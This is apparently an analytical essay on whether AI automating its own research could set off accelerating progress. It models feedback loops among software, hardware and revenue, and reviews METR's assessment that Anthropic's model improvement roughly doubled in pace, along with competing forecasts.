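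Chip production is a small part of the economy, so wartime aircraft production is the closer comparison. For two years, TSMC's packaging lines grew even faster than that, although a packaging line is much simpler than a fab.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years across all types, but every six months for humanoid robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Humanoids need high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a joint move slowly and exactly, and current suppliers make enough for about 500,000 robots a year. At the recent pace, humanoid production would reach that limit in two and a half years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand capacity as demand grows.

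The third stage is the most speculative. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so nature already makes small brains that quickly, although a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory would have a longer minimum doubling time than the essay allows, because of the energy it needs. If panels take a year to return the energy used to make them, a factory that used all its power to make more panels would still take about eight months to double its power supply. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a few days on sunlight alone, so this is a limit of present solar panels rather than of physics. The calculation still suggests that going from yearly doublings to weekly ones would need very different technology, not just more experience with the current kind.

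### What could better AI do about the obstacles?

Input-output tables describe whole industries, so they don't show when only one company can make a particular machine. The hardware supply chain has several such companies. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC is more openly using the bargaining power that its technical lead and scale give it. Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip factory might have offered a way around TSMC. TSMC is discussing using Terafab's capacity, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant.

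AI could help these suppliers get more working chips from each wafer, or design chips that use less of whatever is scarce. Helping a competitor catch up would take longer. Forethought notes that much of the knowledge needed passes from master to apprentice inside the chip companies, which makes it hard to collect as training data. Chipmakers also have to prove that any new machine works in a factory. TSMC is waiting until 2030 to adopt the newest lithography machines, later than some competitors, because it wants them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

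Financial caution also slows suppliers. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and Zhang reports analysts' forecasts of $75–90 billion for 2027. That would be a rise of roughly 20% to 45%, while its biggest customers have been increasing their own investment by 70% a year. A fab has to earn money for many years, so TSMC tries to judge whether demand will last. Cleverer engineers, human or AI, don't remove the risk that demand will fall, but customers could reduce TSMC's exposure to it by paying in advance.

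Power is a looser constraint than chips for now, according to the chipmaker TSMC. Park reports that TSMC sent teams to the United States to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction, and still concluded that demand exceeded what it could make. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. Together these rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rose about 1.4-fold a year.

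If world AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves about 1.4-fold a year, AI's electricity demand grows about 1.75-fold a year, doubling every 15 months. Even Binder's automated economy takes four years to double its electricity supply the first time. AI would therefore have to use a growing share of the supply, which is feasible while that share is small.

Better AI could help more with power than with fabs, because more efficient chips and algorithms get more work from each watt. It could also speed up the engineering studies that come before a new grid connection. But the connection still requires making transformers and putting up power lines, and a data centre that generates its own power needs turbines or solar panels instead.

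Permission to build depends least on technology. Local governments can refuse it, and residents may object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills. Restrictions in the United States would matter most, because 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

AI could design data centres that use less water and make less noise, and companies could pay for new power lines so that residents' bills don't rise, but residents could still refuse. Binder argues that restrictions would only move construction to places that allow it, because the profits would be so large. This is plausible over a decade, but less so for a data centre that has to open in two years, because a company that changes sites has to find land, power and permission again.

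## Can several weak feedback loops add up to a strong one?

A software feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate on fixed hardware could still accelerate if chips and budgets grow too. Better software helps engineers design better chips, those chips let companies run more AI researchers, and both help companies earn money to invest in further improvements. Software and hardware could therefore produce an explosion together even if neither could alone.

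*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The economy also reinvests some of its output in research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

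Reinvestment alone doesn't make growth explosive in an ordinary economy. Higher output pays for more machines, but each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to use it. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, investment can add labour as well as machines. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

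### A worked example with two sectors

Suppose that software and hardware affect each other as follows. Hardware here means the total computing power available, and all the numbers are invented.

| | If software is 1% better | If hardware is 1% greater |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves | 0.8% faster | 0.6% faster |
| Hardware grows | 0.3% faster | 0.5% faster |

As in the single-loop condition, a sector's growth rate rises only if its speed of improvement goes up by a larger percentage than its level. A 1% improvement in software makes it improve only 0.8% faster, and the corresponding figure for hardware is 0.5%, so neither meets this condition alone.

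If software rises by 2% and hardware by 1%, software then improves 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2% faster, and hardware grows 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1% faster. Each speed has risen by 1.1 times the percentage that its level rose, so both growth rates rise.

A table of numbers like this is a matrix, and the factor 1.1 is its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a mix of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged, in this case two parts software to one part hardware. Cunningham and colleagues write each entry as

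M_ij = d log(dX_i/dt) / d log X_j

where X_i and X_j are things that accumulate, such as algorithmic efficiency or chips. Growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of M is above 1, however many sectors there are.

When two sectors are each too weak alone, the combination passes if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-effects give 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the shortfalls give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the combination passes. If better software made hardware grow only 0.1% faster, the first product would be 0.06 and the combination would fail. Help in only one direction is never enough. If better software did nothing for hardware, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.8, no matter how much hardware helped software.

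### Adding money to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same test to a model that includes money, and find that it reduces to a sum of three channels. The values below are again only illustrative. In this example, a 1% rise in either algorithmic efficiency or training compute makes AI 1% more capable, which speeds up algorithmic research by 0.3% and raises output by 0.2%. A 1% rise in compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up that research by 0.75%, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5.

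| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI finds better algorithms | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Better AI pays for larger training runs | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Better AI pays for more experiments and AI researchers | 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

Each channel is well below 1, but their sum exceeds the threshold of 1. The sum is sensitive to how much money better AI brings in. If AI that is 1% more capable raised output by 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the two money channels would halve and the sum would fall to 0.85, below the threshold.

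The second channel involves no research, so if it were strong enough, it could in principle sustain acceleration without new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also include the data generated by wider use of AI in this channel, but the example leaves it out.

The sum assumes that a 1% rise in output leads companies to acquire 1% more compute. That is reasonable for a single company, which can buy more chips without much effect on their price. It is doubtful for the whole industry while chip factories are at full capacity, because some of the extra money would only push up prices.

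### How much automation would it take?

Davidson and colleagues calibrate their model with Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the returns to research for the economy and its industries, and with Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of progress in language models. In the model, the economy's long-run growth rate would double if AI took over 8% of tasks in every sector, and growth would become explosive at 13%.

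A simplified calculation gives the same 13%, using round values of r: 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for technology in the wider economy. Suppose AI can do a share f of the tasks everywhere, and the AI workforce grows by 1%. Research effort rises by f × 1%, so in the long run software improves by the same amount and hardware by f × 5%. Output rises by about f × 1% because the new AI workers produce things, and by about another f × 0.5% because technology improves. (The 0.5 is 0.32 divided by labour's share of income, about 0.6, since higher output also pays for more ordinary machines.) Better software, better hardware and more money all enlarge the AI workforce, so the original 1% leads to a further f × 7.5%, which is more than 1% if f is above 13%.

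The same arithmetic shows what happens without some of the loops:

| Version of the model | Sum of the loops | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 7.5 | 13% |
| No software progress | 6.5 | 15% |
| Spending on chips stays constant | 6 | 17% |
| No hardware progress | 2.5 | 40% |
| Software progress only | 1 | 100% |

Hardware accounts for most of the result. If thinking had a weight of only one third in hardware research, the required share of tasks would rise from 13% to 24%.

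In the last row, software reaches the threshold only when AI does all of the research, and even then progress is exponential rather than accelerating. But in one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified version, the total is 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 1.3. It would stay above 1 even if r for software were as low as 0.7, a value at which progress from software alone would slow down.

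These low thresholds depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks from human work. The 13% is therefore best read as the threshold in an economy without bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. However, the evidence for rapid automation comes mostly from software work, and automation could be much slower in hardware laboratories, hospitals and building sites.

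### Money arrives before the economy grows

If the money channel depended on growth in national output, it might take decades to matter. In an earlier draft of their paper on weak links, Jones and Tonetti calculated that accelerating automation would make American output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been.

AI companies don't have to wait that long. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in their model can mean one AI company's revenue instead of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), and that this version of the loop is already running. Anthropic's revenue reached nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210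 billion on capital investment in the same quarter, up 84% in a year.

A company with a promising model can even buy chips long before customers pay for them, because most AI laboratories' budgets have depended more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), for example, reports purchase and lease commitments that equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

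Investors' expectations can also slow the loop. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see the returns from each step before paying for the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Compute can grow about 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years to build and assess, but only about 2.2-fold a year if it takes three.

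### Could AI outgrow the economy that pays for it?

AI revenue and investment can grow much faster than the economy only while they are a small part of it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of the best arguments against acceleration is that productivity may rise too slowly to support ever larger investments in AI, so that developers "run out of GDP".

Past investment booms give a rough idea of how much further AI spending can grow. Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force* cites a consensus forecast that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from 1.4% of American GDP in 2025 to about 2.4% in 2026 and 3% from 2027 to 2029. The telecoms boom peaked at 1.2% in 2000, and the housing boom at 6.6%. If spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would pass the housing peak in less than two years. If the forecast is right, spending will grow only about as fast as GDP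 after 2027, and most further growth in compute will have to come from better chips.

This limit is not fixed, because AI could enlarge the economy that pays for it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much growth would justify what companies are investing. Its scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up between 8% and 39% of the economy. Even 5 points is more than Jones and Tonetti expected by 2040. The scenarios show what investors would have to believe, but investors can be wrong, as they were about telecoms in 2000. If growth on that scale fails to appear, the money channel will weaken when the largest bills are due.

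The argument is strong against any explosion that needs spending to keep multiplying for many years. It is much weaker against a software loop that needs only a few more years of hardware growth to start, because most of the money for those years is already committed.

### The slow loops set the pace

The eigenvalue test determines whether growth accelerates in the long run, but not when. Davidson and colleagues note that if the loops only just pass the threshold, explosive growth could take many decades to reach its singularity. Delays between investment and working chips would make it take even longer. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, which is partly why they leave them out of their calibration.

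In the two-sector example, software alone has a strength of 0.8. If software doubles ten times while the stock of chips stays the same, its growth rate falls to a quarter, because each doubling multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. Computing power would have to grow tenfold to restore the original rate. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 2.5-fold on a later estimate that starts in 2024. At those rates, a tenfold rise takes about two to two and a half years, so even if the ten software doublings took only a few months, software would then advance more slowly until computing power caught up.

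Growth need not wait for new factories to accelerate if the software feedback loop is strong enough on its own. With a strength of 1.1 instead of 0.8, the same ten doublings would double software's growth rate on the chips already installed. New factories would then add to an acceleration that had already begun.

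## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies already use their models for much of their research, so if better AI and faster AI research strongly reinforce each other, new models should be improving faster. Staff from METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to look for this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

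### What METR measured

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for the compute used in different kinds of training, and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also interviewed about 15 employees and studied staffing data and staff surveys. METR worked only from records and interviews, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it did not ask to try the unreleased models.

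The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The index jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means that scores are now rising twice as fast.

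Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

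METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

Estimates also depend on which models they include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests two ordinary causes for that jump. Anthropic may have trained Mythos with more compute than the trend would predict, or tuned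 it to the company's internal benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which counts against the first of these explanations as an account of the whole speed-up. Tuning is harder to rule out because most of the tests belong to Anthropic. The tests also have clear answers, and Anthropic's best models are approaching full marks on more and more of them, so we may learn little from the index about open-ended research.

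### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The total speed-up is 1.9-fold, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's reasons for giving AI so much of the credit.

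Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on whether a shortage of chips will soon slow research, but Anthropic redacted the details, so readers have to take METR's word on the points that matter most here. METR took no payment for the work and kept control of its conclusions, so there is no particular reason to think it was biased.

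Compute could still explain more of the speed-up than METR estimates. METR's confident statement covers training compute but not compute for experiments. Tadepalli attributes much of the company's acceleration to growth in total R&D compute. If that is right, METR's 80% figure is too high.

The index has also sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index's public version began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. So a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself.

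According to METR, AI still cannot make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up so far comes mostly from people working with AI.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

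Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But this kind of task suits AI best, because a computer can measure the result within minutes or hours. Engineers have presumably worked far more on Anthropic's own training code, leaving less room for improvement.

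Other figures show how much researchers use AI. Patel cites Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth using, but they measure an input to research, and a sevenfold rise in spending could bring a much smaller rise in discoveries.

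Staff surveys try to measure the benefit directly. Anthropic took seriously a reported fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how large such a gain would be. AI would have to help the company as much as if its technical staff worked without AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The article calls this very unlikely. Staff may instead be reporting only how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI.

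METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's public estimates have been a little more cautious than its private ones. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the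 models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Public records provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies' self-reports. In a study published in METR's *Notes* in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records of cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for a faster rate of discovery. These records leave out whatever laboratories keep secret, and the study came before the largest mathematical results of that autumn.

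Revenue is a worse guide. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if neither company had accelerated.

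### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace of progress means software improved much more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because growth in training compute contributes a large part of ordinary progress and did not speed up. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

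The table repeats this calculation for other speed-ups, assuming that software used to account for half of all progress.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of four to nine times. A further adjustment raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and researchers then need more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

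The match between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because almost any answer from the staff would have matched some reasonable version of the calculation. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and over that range the required labour speed-up runs from under 3-fold to 25-fold. If labour is given a weight of one third instead of half, doubling the overall pace would take a 27-fold labour speed-up.

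Cotra's reasoning also bears on how much experiments limit research. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute were 0.5, with equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. Software progress could then have become 2.5 to 3 times as fast only if the supply of experiments had also grown faster than before. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, the ceiling on research effort is probably higher than a doubling.

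### Why a speed-up is not yet self-sustaining

Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without new staff or hardware, and Anthropic has been adding both. Its models also improved partly because it trained them with more compute, so some of the extra help researchers now get from AI is due to new chips.

METR's ratio also can't show whether progress is still speeding up. It comes from fitting two straight lines, which compares one steady pace with another, so the result would look much the same whether AI gave research a single boost in late 2025 or a boost that grew every month. Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find suggests that the boost did grow, because the pace would have slipped back if it had stayed fixed. But if the boost grew only enough to offset the rising difficulty, progress would be steady at a faster pace, not accelerating.

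Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop directly, using the same kind of index. In their model, each extra index point makes the next improvement roughly 15% harder, so acceleration sustains itself if each point also makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They then used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point since the launch of coding agents had raised research productivity by about 9%.

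If each point raises research productivity by 15%, productivity doubles every five points. If each point raises it by 9%, doubling takes eight. In the 9% case, with staff and chips fixed, software progress would slow by about 5% with each point gained, and after ten points it would be a little under 60% of its original pace. A laboratory that keeps adding chips and people can offset a slowdown of that size, so the slowdown may not show in its overall pace. The laboratory could even double its pace, as Anthropic may have done, while the feedback loop remained too weak to sustain acceleration on its own.

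In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped make the calculation, call it "very loose" and a first draft. The 9% comes from the kind of self-report that METR has criticised, so the real figure could well be lower.

The value could also be higher by now, since the estimate predates METR's assessment and the paper reports that the value has been rising. For example, if a point added 3% to research productivity in the first half of the period and 15% in the second, the average would still be about 9%. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that recent points must have added more than earlier ones. That makes it plausible that the loop has reached the threshold, but METR's ratio of speeds doesn't establish that it has.

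### Why the forecasts are so far apart

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) draws on the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 9% and 15% imply a gap of only about 1.7 times. Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no runaway explosion soon. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

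Cotra accepts most of this. Both writers think AI's help must keep growing to maintain a given pace of progress, but they disagree about whether it is growing fast enough to speed progress up. In September 2026, Naam saw no sign of acceleration. That was a defensible reading of the public models, but METR's data on internal models are now fairly strong evidence against it.

Another objection is that Naam's result depends on the axes chosen. *General capability* argues that capability has no natural unit, and whether progress seems to speed up can depend on the unit used. Suppose a model's score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 120 in the next, while its time horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 and then 16. Progress is steady in points, but slows from 10% to 9% as a percentage of the score. In hours, the second year's gain is four times the first.

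This problem affects the comparison between 15% and 9% less, because halving the size of a point would roughly halve both figures. The comparison tests whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates, and efficiency is measured in computation, which does have a natural unit. The problem still applies to any claim that capabilities themselves feed back too weakly to accelerate.

Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but within three months reached the opposite conclusion from Naam. Patel now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. Patel also expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

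Much of Patel's argument rests on mathematics, where AI has solved many open problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields. AI research may hold similar opportunities. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already identified its central mechanism. Such opportunities are a good reason to expect a burst of progress once AI searches the existing literature thoroughly, but a weaker reason to expect lasting acceleration, because in the apple-picking model faster research soon uses up the discoveries within reach.

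METR's report surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before the report, all the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. They all now think that AI will probably be good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI, unless companies deliberately slow down.

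Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding on itself, would bring superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the feedback loop must be stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated, and experiments and chips must not limit progress as AI labour grows from ten times to hundreds of times the human staff's output. METR's search for bottlenecks covered only the coming year, in a company whose chip supply was still growing fast.

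## Why is the answer hard to know in advance?

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of its own research on fixed hardware, so forecasters have to guess the outcome from rough measurements made while the numbers of staff and chips were growing.

### Close to the threshold

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the forecast depends heavily on which estimate is used. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. They assume that efficiency initially doubles in 4.5 months, and they ignore shortages of compute and data. Under these assumptions, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

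That tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings of efficiency. The statistical range for computer vision, one of the three fields, extends down to an r of 0.73. With that value and the same β, 8.5 doublings would slow progress to about a fifth of its starting pace.

Even if we knew r precisely, the timing would be uncertain because it also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since duplicated work should keep λ below 1. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months.

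Tadepalli's central estimate is even closer to the threshold. Lowering the returns on efficiency by about 6% would rule out an explosion in that model, and no existing measurement is nearly that accurate. The most relevant estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. With that uncertainty alone, efficiency returns could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2. The price data also cover a different period, from April 2024 to November 2025, while the figures for staff growth start in late 2022.

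### Many equations fit the same past

AI companies added staff and compute together, so we can't tell from their history what extra labour achieves when compute stays fixed. Separating the causes is now even harder because a third input, AI labour, is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If OpenAI's research sped up over those months, an outsider can't tell how much of the gain came from AI labour and how much from new chips, new staff or better models.

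Different equations can also fit the same past data almost equally well. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency makes progress 7% faster. Each later doubling might add 7% of the current pace, so that the gains compound, or only 7% of the original pace. The table gives the pace as a multiple of its starting value.

| Doublings of efficiency | Gains compound | Gains add up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
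| 9.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 15 | 3.8 |

Algorithms have improved by about 9.5 doublings since GPT-2. Over that span, the pace of progress would have risen to 1.9 times its starting level if gains compound, or 1.7 times if they add, and no existing data could distinguish the two. After forty doublings, roughly the room for improvement that Forethought thinks remains, the compounding pace would be four times the additive one. If there were no limit to improvement, only compounding gains would lead to a singularity.

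It is also hard to tell in advance which of the two equations for training compute, A × T or min(A, T) × T, is right, because they give different results only when training runs stop keeping pace with algorithms. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested models of this kind against growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

Ord shows that the problem is more general, because whether there is a singularity depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has reached. For example, a laboratory's doublings might take 4, 5 and 6 months as ideas get harder to find. If AI then takes over the last human tasks and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 21 months of the start. Anyone who measured only the first 15 months would have forecast a slowdown. Another laboratory's doublings might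 take 4, 2 and 1 months and then stay at one month each. Anyone who extrapolated from the first three would have wrongly forecast a singularity.

Local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation. Ord still counts them as limited evidence, and I. J. Good's argument gains some support if measurements show that each improvement in AI speeds up research more than proportionally. Ord also recommends looking at how the strength of the loop has been changing and how far generation times could fall.

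Data on human researchers are also little help in predicting what cleverer researchers would achieve, because a company can hire more people but can't make all of them several times cleverer. The first AI researchers will probably work much like a large human staff, though, so low returns to human effort would still be evidence against an early explosion.

### The choice of scale

Chess programs have gained a fairly steady number of points each year on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players, so their progress looks linear. The scale is logarithmic, and every 100 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8. Measured by those odds, a program that gains 100 points a year is improving exponentially. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer one description to the other.

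General measures of AI also lack a fixed unit. *General capability* contrasts them with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but no benchmark can show how much better.

Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can change whether progress seems to accelerate. It can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a singularity in one measure can mislead, because some measures can reach infinity while other abilities stay limited. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the chance of a mistake in any given hour falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average time rises from 100 hours to 1,000. If the chance falls to zero, the average time is infinite, although the system has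 only gone from 99.9% reliable to fully reliable.

Similarly, a model with an infinite time horizon by METR's measure could do the kinds of task in METR's tests perfectly, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples, remembering what it learned on the job, or having original ideas.

### Data that only companies have

AI companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could therefore take over much of the companies' research without outsiders noticing. They find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

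Anthropic, for instance, has sorted its work on developing AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. Tadepalli's model needs this task-level data, but Anthropic published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli had to rely on METR's test tasks.

Seeing a company's private evidence would not be enough to settle the question. METR saw much of Anthropic's and reports that a good deal of what the company redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Experts can disagree even about what a single public number implies. Kwa (2026) estimates productivity from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of METR's researchers disagree with the estimate.

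### How far apart are the forecasts?

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, whether AI progress would triple in speed. The study defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth in hardware counted as well as better software, so progress could triple in speed without a software intelligence explosion.

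| What forecasters were told to assume | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

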